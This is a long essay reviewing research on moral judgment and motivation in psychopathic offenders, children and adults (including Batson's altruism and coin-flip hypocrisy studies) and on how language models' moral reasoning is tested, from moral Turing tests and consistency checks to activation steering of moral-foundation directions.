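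The psychopathic offenders mistakenly said that even talking in class would be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Blair had expected them to say instead that hitting would be fine if the teacher allowed it, as someone who thinks that morality is just a set of rules should. He suggested that they condemned everything to convince the staff that they had reformed. If so, their answers showed what they wanted from the interviewer, but not necessarily what they thought about talking in class.

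Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the task in 2012 so that an offender had nothing to gain by condemning everything. They gave 109 offenders a list of acts, told them how many of the acts other people had rated as wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to sort the acts accordingly. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest, although performance did vary with intelligence and some components of psychopathy. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

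This seems right as a reply to Blair, but in the new task an offender can sort the list correctly if he knows which acts other people condemn, whether or not he thinks them wrong. The study therefore weakens the case that psychopathic offenders lack moral concepts, but it does not show that they use those concepts in their own judgments.

### The happy victimizer

Young children also seem to know that an act is wrong without expecting the person who does it to feel bad. In 1988 the German psychologists Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children aged four, six and eight illustrated stories about a child who is tempted to take another child's sweets or chestnuts. They first asked whether the child in the story was allowed to take them, to check that the listener knew the rule, and then asked how the child felt (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020, *Happy Victimizing in Emerging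 Adulthood*). When the child had taken the sweets or chestnuts, 74 per cent of four-year-olds thought the child would feel good, as did 40 per cent of six-year-olds and 10 per cent of eight-year-olds (Jambon et al., 2021). Psychologists now call a wrongdoer who feels good about the act a "happy victimizer".

Nunner-Winkler and Sodian took the answers to mean that children learn moral rules first and acquire the motivation to follow them later. If this is right, an adult who hears a four-year-old say that stealing is wrong should not assume that the child cares about it as an adult would.

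But the researchers had asked the children to predict what someone else would feel. A four-year-old who has recently worked out that people are pleased when they get what they want will say that a thief who got the sweets he wanted is pleased. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian point out in their later review that children do not usually understand mixed feelings until about age eight. They also report that young children expected a bystander to be upset at seeing someone hurt, and that two-year-olds already show guilt, which affects how they treat others afterwards. Children can therefore feel guilt themselves years before they expect a thief to feel it.

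Children expect bad feelings more often when asked how they would feel if they had done something wrong themselves, but in one study more than half of the five- and six-year-olds still said they would feel good. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* describes a similar test with stories about stealing chocolate, pushing a child off a swing and failing to help or share. The children said the behaviour was not okay in 99 per cent of their answers. When asked how they would feel if they had done it, they gave positive emotions in 42 per cent of answers and negative ones in 40 per cent.

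These answers are somewhat related to behaviour. A meta-analysis of 42 studies (with more than 8,000 participants, according to *When Being Bad Feels Good*) found that children and adolescents who expect wrongdoers to feel bad behave somewhat less antisocially. The link with helpful behaviour was weaker. In a long-running German study, however, children who seemed more morally motivated than their peers at nine tended to seem slightly less so at eighteen (a correlation of −0.21). The researchers changed their method of measurement in between, which may explain the reversal, but the result is still a difficulty for the view that a child's answer measures her lasting moral motivation.

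Adults, too, sometimes mispredict their own feelings. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko cite experiments in which people expected to feel guilty if they cheated, but those who did cheat felt better afterwards than those who did not. Typical four-year-olds, who expect wrongdoers to feel good, would have predicted this correctly. As Kagan warns in *Three Unresolved Issues in Human Morality*, conclusions about moral emotions that rest only on interviews or questionnaires are limited to that evidence.

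### Who helps when it is easy to leave

Ordinary adults clearly have moral concepts, but their motives are still hard to establish, and Kant thought we could never be certain of them. The American psychologist Daniel Batson sought evidence short of certainty by designing situations in which people with different motives would be likely to make different choices.

Batson defends the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that feeling concern for someone in need produces a desire to help for that person's sake. The main rival hypothesis is that people help to end their own discomfort, like the agent at the lever, which wants quiet. Someone with that motive could also end the discomfort by leaving, so Batson varied how easy it was to leave.

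The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the first experiment in a 1981 paper by Batson and his colleagues. Each student watched what she thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, trying to do a task while receiving electric shocks. It was in fact a recording, and Elaine was an actor. Elaine appeared to be suffering, and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place.

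Half the students learned that if they refused they could go. The rest would have to watch Elaine go through eight more trials. To vary how much concern the students felt, the researchers had shown each of them a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half the students, Elaine's values and interests closely matched their own, and for the other half they were very different. There were eleven students in each of the four groups, and these are the numbers who agreed to take the shocks:

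| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine very different (low empathy) | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Elaine very similar (high empathy) | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The students who had little in common with Elaine behaved as if they wanted to end their own discomfort. Most of them helped when they would otherwise have had to watch, and most left when they could. Most of the students who had more in common with her helped whether or not they could leave. Eleven is a small sample, but Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments, with other people in need and other ways of making it easy or hard to leave.

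When students were told that the shocks would be "clearly painful", even those who felt a good deal of empathy helped less if they could leave. This suggests that the prospect of a fairly modest sacrifice can outweigh people's concern for a stranger. It does not refute Batson, since a person can care about Elaine and care more about avoiding pain.

The strongest egoistic reply is that leaving the room may not end the distress. Anyone who walked out on her own mother in agony would expect to keep thinking about it. If the students who felt for Elaine expected to stay distressed about her after leaving, then helping was their best way to feel better even when they were free to go, and the experiment doesn't distinguish egoistic from altruistic motives.

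Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a student who is free to leave is moved by concern for Elaine rather than by her own discomfort, and puts the probability of helping from concern at 10 in 11. If students moved by discomfort would help as rarely as the low-empathy group did, 2 times in 11, then by Bayes' theorem seeing the student help raises the probability of concern to 0.83. If they expected Elaine to stay on their minds, they might help about as often as students who had to keep watching, say 9 times in 11, and the probability of concern would rise only to 0.53.

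In 2009 Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested the reply by also varying how easily people thought they could stop thinking about the person in need. Those who felt empathy still tended to help when they thought this would be easy. This answers the objection fairly well, at least for situations like Batson's, where the person in need is a stranger.

Another objection is that helpers do not regard the other person as fully separate from themselves. Cialdini et al. argued in 1997 that people help because of a sense of "oneness", which they measured by asking people to choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and to rate how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the person in need. But a woman who picks overlapping circles to represent herself and her sister doesn't think that she is her sister. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, helping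 would be selfish in the relevant sense only if the helper believed that the two were literally one person. Batson's team also ran experiments that corrected what they saw as flaws in the oneness studies, and found that empathy contributed to helping.

Some selfish explanations remain untested. In other experiments, Batson made sure that nobody would know if a participant refused to help, and those with high empathy still helped. But a participant might have helped because she believed that God would punish her for refusing. The evidence still makes it likely that some people sometimes help a stranger for the stranger's sake, though many people in the same experiments behaved as the selfish explanation predicts.

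The result cannot simply be extended to toddlers and apes. In a reply published by the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson accepted that much of the helping by children and nonhuman primates probably does not come from empathic concern. He left open whether this helping is altruistic for some other reason.

### The coin that favours its owner

A person who takes Elaine's place out of sympathy for her resembles the agent at the lever that is moved by another's distress. Batson also studied people who had reason to act on a moral principle, like the agent that judges it ought to help. He calls the wish to uphold such a principle "principlism", and his results for these people were less flattering.

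In a study published in 1997, Batson and his colleagues had students assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant they would not meet. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The researchers told the students that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for instance by flipping a coin, and provided a coin. Each student then decided alone, and the other participant would believe that chance had determined the assignment.

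Ten of the twenty students flipped the coin. Nine of those ten gave themselves the better task, and so did nine of the ten who had not flipped it. If all ten flippers had obeyed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1 per cent, so some must have ignored the result, flipped again, or decided afterwards which side was theirs. Yet the students who had flipped the coin rated their decision as more moral than the others rated theirs.

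No one can tell which of the nine cheated, since about five of them would have won honestly. An observer who watched any one of them flip the coin and take the raffle task would have seen what looked like a fair procedure. The observer could detect the cheating only by comparing the group's results with what honest flipping would have produced.

Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral, even to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. A kinder explanation is that some students meant to abide by the coin and gave in to temptation when they lost. In 1999 Batson's team labelled the two sides of the coin, so that nobody could decide afterwards what heads had meant, and most people who flipped it still gave themselves the better task. People who flipped it while facing a mirror did not favour themselves. The mirror may have made it harder for them to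 avoid comparing what they did with what they thought was fair, though it did not change what they could win or who would find out.

### What these designs need language for

An interview requires language, so Turiel's question about a school with no rule against pushing has no obvious equivalent for a chimpanzee. Batson's experiments measure a choice, but he used language to set it up. The students learned about Elaine's values from a questionnaire and about her childhood trauma from Elaine herself, and they were told they could leave.

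Some of this can be done without words. A rat or a toddler can learn from experience that a door leads to a quiet room, and an experimenter can use a familiar companion where Batson used a person similar to the participant. The follow-up by Stocks and his colleagues would be much harder to adapt, because it depends on what people expect to be thinking about later. A rat that leaves its companion in trouble might forget the companion at once or stay upset, and the experimenter cannot tell it which to expect.

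The coin study needs language for a different reason. A hypocrite must accept a standard of fairness, or at least want to seem to, and the students had read what most people considered fair before deciding. A capuchin that keeps its grape while its partner gets cucumber may be just as selfish as the students, but it isn't pretending to be fair unless it has some idea of a fair share.

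## Tests of the moral answers AI systems give

Unlike a chimpanzee, a language model can answer moral questions, such as whether pushing would be wrong at a school that allowed it, or whether Heinz should steal the drug. But its training text probably includes these questions and decades of commentary on them, so its answers are harder to interpret than a four-year-old's. In some of the best-known studies, researchers set this difficulty aside and asked readers how good the answers seemed.

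### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether someone exchanging written messages with it could tell it from a person. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral talk from a human's. By some definitions, a machine that the judges cannot pick out is morally intelligent. Because a machine could fail this test by giving better answers than a person would, they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

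In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They asked 68 philosophy students to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers paired one of the best student answers with GPT-4's first answer to a prompt that set a limit of 600 characters. Then 286 American adults compared the paired answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

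Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the student's, but saw no difference in compassion. They also agreed with GPT-4 more often, though the margin was modest. Out of ten pairs, they sided with GPT-4 in about two more than they sided with the student, on average. GPT-4 thus passed the comparative test but failed the original one, because once participants learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, four in five of them picked it out more than half the time. They mentioned word choice and length most often as clues.

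In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and her colleagues held GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to a higher standard by comparing its advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to *The Decoder*, the raters found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and equally nuanced. *Scientific American* quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

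That conclusion goes beyond the ratings. Ratings from nine hundred people can establish that readers find advice thoughtful, which is some evidence that the advice is good, since readers can recognise a sensible reason. But readers also respond to things that have little to do with whether advice is sound. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings in their study to style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) reports that readers' trust in such advice depends partly on whether they are told its source, although disclosing the source does not change the quality of the advice.

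### Why readers see a mind behind the words

Mind perception is psychologists' term for how people attribute mental capacities to others. In 2007 Heather Gray and her colleagues found that people do this along two dimensions. Agency covers capacities such as planning and self-control, and experience covers feelings such as fear and pain. People blame something more for what it does when they see more agency in it, and they think it deserves more protection from harm when they see more experience in it.

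People often see agency in a machine while denying that it feels anything. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom asked adults to rate a boy, a humanoid robot and a toy bear on scales from 0 to 3. The robot scored 1.79 for agency, against 2.49 for the boy. It scored only 0.34 for experience, about the same as the bear. Children aged 4 to 13 gave the robot 1.75 for experience. Both groups rated the same robot, so the difference must come from the raters.

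This helps to explain how a well-written answer can persuade a reader that its author has moral understanding. Participants who read GPT-4's passages thought people had written them, and GPT-4's advantage was greatest for intelligence. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) notes that people are more likely to think a conversational system can make morally relevant decisions if they find it intelligent. A reader can therefore infer from orderly sentences that their author is intelligent, and then that it is a moral agent, without any evidence of what produced the sentences.

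People are more likely to credit a machine with a mind when they are trying to predict what it will do next. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, describe an experiment in which people watched videos of robots doing things such as clearing dishes from a table. Those paid to predict the robot's next action credited it with more of a mind than those who simply watched. Theriault and Young also discuss chess champion Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game, a bug caused the computer to choose a move at random, and it made a disastrous rook move. The strangeness of the move reportedly shook Kasparov, who later accused IBM of letting a grandmaster choose moves for the machine.

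Language is an even stronger cue than clever play, because until recently almost everything that could hold a varied conversation was a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the resulting anthropomorphism "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. They also acknowledge that some of what people attribute to a language model may still be correct.

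### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues at several institutions argued in *Nature* that researchers had been testing for the wrong thing. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to give them for morally relevant reasons. "You can perform well but not understand," says Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, in UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

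Kant's shopkeeper charges a child the fair price, and a customer can approve of the price without learning why he charges it. Language models also raise what Haas and her colleagues call the facsimile problem, because a model may only have learned to imitate moral reasoning.

The way developers train models makes the problem hard to avoid. A model first learns to predict text that includes advice columns, sermons and court judgments, so it has to be able to write like a columnist. Developers then train it by rewarding answers that human raters or other models judge to be good, including morally good. A model could succeed at both stages by working out what matters in a situation or, at least on familiar kinds of question, by learning which phrases usually accompany which kinds of story. Since training rewards both, a sensible answer to a familiar question is nearly as likely from a model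 that lacks moral competence as from one that has it.

Agreement with people is a poor measure of competence, as a comparison with mathematics shows. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that multiplication always makes a number bigger, so nobody would call it a competent mathematician.

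Haas and her colleagues therefore recommend adversarial tests, designed to expose imitation, alongside confirmatory tests, which check for signs of competence. The questions should be new to the model, and the obvious response should sometimes be wrong. UAB Reporter mentions an example from their paper in which artificial insemination leads to an odd family relationship. Moore and Gottlieb give a similar pair of cases in *Moral evaluations*, a set of university class notes. A man is infertile, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on sleeping with the wife and keeping it from his son. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent. Either way, the child will be the husband's half-sibling. A model that has only learned to condemn anything resembling incest may condemn both arrangements,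 although the second involves no deception and no sex between in-laws.

The tests should also repeat each question in different words and formats. Researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it asked for a short written reply or offered multiple choices. Finally, the tests should vary the details of a case to see which ones affect the answer. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but usually fine if it keeps her surprise party a secret, so adding that detail should usually change a model's answer, while changing the day of the week should not.

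Testers cannot always assume that everyone agrees about which details matter. The orthodox Hindus whom Shweder interviewed thought it mattered a great deal whether a man ate chicken the day after his father's death or on some other day. If a model ignored the date, an examiner in Chicago would think it competent, but one in Bhubaneswar would think it had missed something important. Haas and her colleagues call this the problem of pluralism and suggest that developing tests for different cultures may take an international effort.

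### Changing one detail at a time

Suppose a researcher tells a model that Mara promised to return her neighbour's ladder on Saturday but wants to keep it another week to finish painting her shed. The researcher asks whether she may do so without asking the neighbour. The model says no, because she promised and he may need it.

The researcher then changes Saturday to Sunday, which makes no moral difference. In another version, the day is still Saturday, but the neighbour has since told Mara that he has bought a new ladder and she can keep the old one as long as she likes. That does make a difference, because he has released her from the promise. Four hypotheses about the model lead to these predictions:

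| What produces the model's answer | Sunday instead of Saturday | The neighbour has released her |
|---|---|---|
| It weighs the promise and the neighbour's needs | Still no | Changes to yes |
| It associates breaking a promise with wrongdoing | Still no | Still no |
| It responds to incidental features of the wording | May change | May or may not change |
| It has learned from examples that permission makes things acceptable | Still no | Changes to yes |

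A model that weighs considerations and one that only associates broken promises with wrongdoing would be almost equally likely to give the original answer. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the model weighs considerations. If such a model would say yes with probability 0.9 after the neighbour releases Mara from her promise, and a model that relies on the association would do so with probability 0.2, then a yes raises the observer's probability to 0.82.

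The same answer doesn't rule out a model that has learned from examples what permission does, because such a model would say yes just as often. To test for this, the researcher needs a detail that bears on the case in a way few people have written about. For example, the neighbour's release might come in a letter that Mara knows was meant for someone else. A model relying only on past examples of permission would probably say she can keep the ladder. The more such complications the model handles well, the harder it becomes to say what the imitation is supposed to lack.

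Each version also needs many trials. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single change from no to yes might be chance.

### Finding what matters in an untidy case

Another weakness of the ladder case is that it includes almost nothing but the relevant facts. In real life, Mara would also know that it looked like rain, that the shed was green and that the neighbour had been coughing. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' ethical abilities and found that the vast majority used scenarios in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts.

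Kilov and colleagues tested whether this makes models look better than they are. In their first experiment, they gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, twelve short cases from earlier research. They asked each model which features mattered morally, how much and why, what conclusion followed, and what other information would help. They also collected answers from 22 members of the public and kept the best one for each case. Then 590 people compared pairs of answers.

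None of the six models did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. Their margins were again small. GPT-4o had the largest, and the published estimate implies that people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote twelve new cases and hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones. They also added professional philosophers to the comparison. This time several of the models were significantly worse than humans at identifying the relevant features.

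This is good evidence against taking the earlier results at face value, since a model that weighed considerations well should not depend so much on someone else having listed them. But the new cases contained more irrelevant detail than the old ones, and they could not have been in the models' training data. Either difference could have caused the drop. The models are also now fairly old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant detail.

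*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) concludes that the tests are to blame for some of the bad results. It re-examines MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers wrote rubrics listing what a good analysis should include. Models' free-form answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the philosophers' points. Lazar had also worked on the experiments with Kilov, so he was not predisposed to dismiss bad results.

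Zhu and Lazar argued that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had been listing everything relevant while the models had been answering a question. An adviser may see a consideration and leave it out because it would not change the advice. So they gave the models the philosophers' task and had them write rubrics for 100 of the cases:

| Model | Share of the philosophers' points in its rubrics | Score for its free-form answers |
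|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models also raised points that the philosophers had missed. Across eleven models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. They chose the cases that seemed to contain the most points unique to the philosophers, so the full set would probably favour the models even more. 44 per cent of the philosophers' rubrics broke MoReBench's rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them to comply raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

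These results are strong evidence that leading models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they reason morally. LLaMA 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, wrote rubrics that captured nearly as many of the philosophers' points as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, but its free-form answers were much worse. Listing considerations therefore seems easier than using them. A model that lists "the patient's autonomy" and "the effect on the family" for every medical dilemma will often be right. Zhu and Lazar regard the rubrics as evidence of what a model knows, and organising that knowledge into a sound answer as a separate ability.

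The relevant facts were also fairly prominent in the MoReBench cases, so the reanalysis does not overturn the result from Kilov's cluttered cases. A model may treat a neighbour's illness as relevant when the case states it, and still miss it when the only sign is a cough mentioned among other details.

The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* concludes that leading models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. The evidence supports this for cases that someone has written out in a paragraph.

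### Reasons that sound mature

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Kohlberg's six stages to classify the reasons models give for their moral answers. They put six dilemmas, including Heinz's, to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and varied the instructions. They collected more than 600 responses and had other language models assign each one to a stage. These models placed 86 per cent of the responses at stages 5 or 6, where people appeal to abstract principles. The researchers estimate that only about 20 per cent of human responses reach those stages, and that about half are at stage 4, where people appeal to law and social order. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, gave mostly stage 5 or 6 responses.

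Kasat and colleagues think training has given models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it, which they call "moral ventriloquism". This is plausible, but the models' high scores are weak evidence for it. Children start with few moral reasons and acquire better ones over many years. A model learns from philosophers and children's stories at the same time, so there is no reason to expect a competent one to go through an early stage of reasoning from fear of punishment.

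Each model also scored at almost the same stage on all six dilemmas, whereas people's stages vary from one dilemma to another. Kasat and colleagues argue that a system giving identical outputs for different problems is not reasoning about the problems. But a stage is a very coarse description of an answer. A judge who appeals to people's rights both when deciding about a theft and when deciding who should leave a lifeboat would get the same score twice, and might have thought carefully about both.

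Most worryingly, the researchers found that some models gave justifications that did not match their choices. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B showed the largest gaps, arguing at stages 5 or 6 for choices that the researchers considered typical of stages 3 or 4. If a model's stated reasons do not fit its choice, they probably did not produce it. For most models, though, reasons and choices corresponded fairly closely.

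Even the mismatches are difficult to interpret. Kohlberg scored reasons, and people at every stage can give either answer about Heinz, so it is doubtful that a choice belongs to a particular stage. A more direct test would remove the fact that the stated reason depends on. If a model recommends that Heinz steal the drug because it might save his wife's life, the researcher can ask again and add that the drug has turned out to be useless. If the model still recommends the theft and gives the same reason, its recommendation did not depend on that reason.

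### Whether the answers are consistent

A competent judge should not change her mind because someone rephrases the question. Kilov and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which models scored at supposedly superhuman levels on sets of ethical questions, but reversed their verdicts when the questions were reworded without changing their moral content. Zhu and Lazar mention a more recent study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

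Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for a different kind of consistency, called transitivity. If a judge thinks that injuring someone is worse than betraying a friend, and that betraying a friend is worse than desecrating a shrine, she should also think that injuring someone is worse than desecrating a shrine. Nobody can rank a set of wrongs without judgements that are transitive in this way. Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short stories about seven kinds of wrong and made them choose the worse one. They used six groups of stories, from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which produced twelve sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all.

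In 36 of the 60 sets, the wrongs could be ranked by which one the model favoured in each pair. A model that chose at random would produce a ranking in only about one set in 400 (seven wrongs make 21 pairs, so the probability is 7!/2²¹). But the preferences behind the rankings were often slight. In just eight sets, the model gave the choice that fitted the ranking a probability of at least 90 per cent in every pair, and six of those sets came from GPT-5.2.

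Swapping which story came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of stories, Grok judged physical harm to be the worst of the seven wrongs when the stories came in one order and the second least bad when they came in the other, although the order has no bearing on how serious it is to hurt someone.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models now had a neat ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people would rank them. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of those from the individual sets. A researcher who looked only at averages would have credited these models with stable values that they did not show in any single set.

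High correlations can mislead in a similar way. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' predictions with 940 people's ratings of 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but were clearly off in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good acts higher and bad acts lower than people did.

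Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, carried out something like the ladder test on a large scale. They argue that before anyone asks whether a model has the right values, its choices should meet four conditions:

- **Stability.** Rewording a case does not change the choice.
- **Monotonicity.** As one morally relevant quantity rises, the choice may switch once but does not switch back.
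- **Decisiveness.** The model does not choose as if by tossing a coin.
- **Pareto viability.** The model does not pick an option when everyone concerned prefers another and the rules allow it.

In one of their three scenarios, the model plays a customer support agent whose employer wants it to flag customers with unsuitable plans. A confused elderly customer has already refused an upgrade because of the cost. The researchers raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, worded each step in five ways, and ran each of the 25 versions 100 times. A model would satisfy monotonicity if it never recommended the upgrade, or if it recommended it while it was cheap and stopped at some higher price. It would violate monotonicity if it stopped and then started again as the price rose. Further versions added facts that made one option better for everybody.

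None of the nine models met the conditions in all three scenarios, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that one can meaningfully align with human values.

That is a large conclusion to draw from three scenarios. The main versions were also dilemmas with two defensible options, so a model that wavered between them was not wavering between right and wrong. In Mara's case, changing the answer with the day of the week would plainly be a mistake. Still, the moral considerations cannot explain why some models went from almost never recommending the upgrade to almost always recommending it when only the wording changed.

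### Whether people would pass

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have warned that people who evaluate language models can be biased against them as well as in their favour. One form of this anthropocentric bias is to treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, when something incidental to the ability may have caused the failure. Another is to deny that a model is competent merely because it succeeds by a different method than humans use.

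Both warnings apply to the studies above. Wasson and colleagues inferred each choice from the probabilities the models gave to the first word of their answers, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They note that models have sometimes reached different conclusions when given room to elaborate. A person who had to name the worse of two crimes immediately after reading about them might also be inconsistent. The philosophers' rubrics created a similar problem for the models' free-form answers, since an answer could lose marks for omitting something the model was able to mention. Expecting a model to progress through Kohlberg's stages means requiring it to develop competence the way humans do.

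People also fail some of these tests. Wasson and colleagues note that framing and order can reverse human moral choices too. Many of Haidt's participants could not defend their verdict on the siblings, and Batson's students called their use of the coin moral while ignoring how it landed. A student quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's notes asked whether anyone could prove that people are morally competent by the standard Haas and her colleagues set for models. Probably nobody could, if the standard required every judgement to depend only on relevant considerations. Competence must allow for lapses, so it is more useful to ask how often they occur and what causes them.

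People do better than models in some respects. Studies that allow for occasional errors have found that human moral judgements are transitive, and people beat several of the models on Kilov's cluttered cases. PsyPost reports research in which models were systematically biased towards answering "yes" or "no", while people were not. Such a bias could make a model approve of an act when asked whether to do it but disapprove of the same act when asked whether to refrain, or the reverse. Comparing models with people is more informative than a model's score alone, because it shows whether the test itself was unreasonable.

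The same test, however, is not always equally good evidence about people and models. Someone who has never heard of the Heinz dilemma and sees that a life is at stake has had to work that out. A model that says the same thing may be drawing on thousands of earlier discussions of the case. A fair test for a model may therefore need to be easier than a human one, by allowing time to reason, and harder, by using only unpublished cases.

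## Evidence from inside AI models and from their conduct as agents

An examiner who questions a model sees only its answer, even if the question has never been published. Researchers can also study what happens inside the model between the question and the answer. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers can record all of these numbers, and they can change some of them partway through to see how the output changes, a method called steering.

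Researchers can restart a model from exactly the same point as often as they like and change one thing each time, which they could not do with a child. Their tools for rats are cruder. The drug that made rats less anxious and less likely to free their cagemates affects much of the brain at once, and a rat remembers earlier trials.

Take a moral distinction, such as the one between hurting someone and breaking a custom. Research on a model can support three different claims about it:

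1. Researchers can read the distinction from the model's activations.
2. The model uses the distinction when it answers questions.
3. The distinction governs what the model does.

The first claim can be true without the second. A radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. The second can be true without the third, since many people give good advice that they don't follow. All three could be true of a model that felt nothing, though Véliz and Semler would disagree about how much the lack of feeling mattered.

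### Locating moral categories

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested the first two claims on 14 models of different sizes. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. They used Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Haidt and other psychologists, which sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

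To find where a model represents care, for example, they proceeded as follows:

1. They assembled about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and about 200 more in which someone merely broke a social norm.
2. They gave each scenario to the model and recorded the activations at its last word or part of a word.
3. They averaged the activations for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for comparison scenarios. The result is a direction, which they calculated separately for each layer.
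4. They gave the model Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation, without showing it the labels, and measured how far each post's activations lay along the care direction.

If *a* and *b* are the averages for the care and comparison scenarios, the direction is *v* = (*a* − *b*) / |*a* − *b*|, and a post with activations *h* scores *v* · *h*. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (5, 2) in the care scenarios and (1, 2) in the comparison scenarios. The averages differ only in the first number, so *v* is (1, 0). A post with activations (4, 7) would score 4, and one with (2, 7) would score 2.

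The social norm scenarios serve the same purpose as the pyjamas in Turiel's interviews. Without them, a direction that seems to represent care might only represent misbehaviour in general.

In all seven base models, Yu and colleagues could distinguish each of the five foundations from the comparison. The models had therefore learned the distinctions from predicting text, before any training in how to behave. Further training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others. It made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model.

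The separation was often modest. It was largest for sanctity in the smallest Qwen model, where the two groups of posts were about 0.7 standard deviations apart, so many posts in one group scored like posts in the other. The smallest separation was about 0.16. The researchers reported each separation at the layer where it was greatest, so these figures are somewhat higher than those for a typical layer.

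### Changing the activations

Yu and colleagues tested whether the models used these directions by having them fill in a questionnaire about moral values. While a model rated a statement, they added a multiple *α* of one direction *v* to its activations *h*, giving *h*′ = *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* pushes the model towards the foundation, and a negative one pushes it away.

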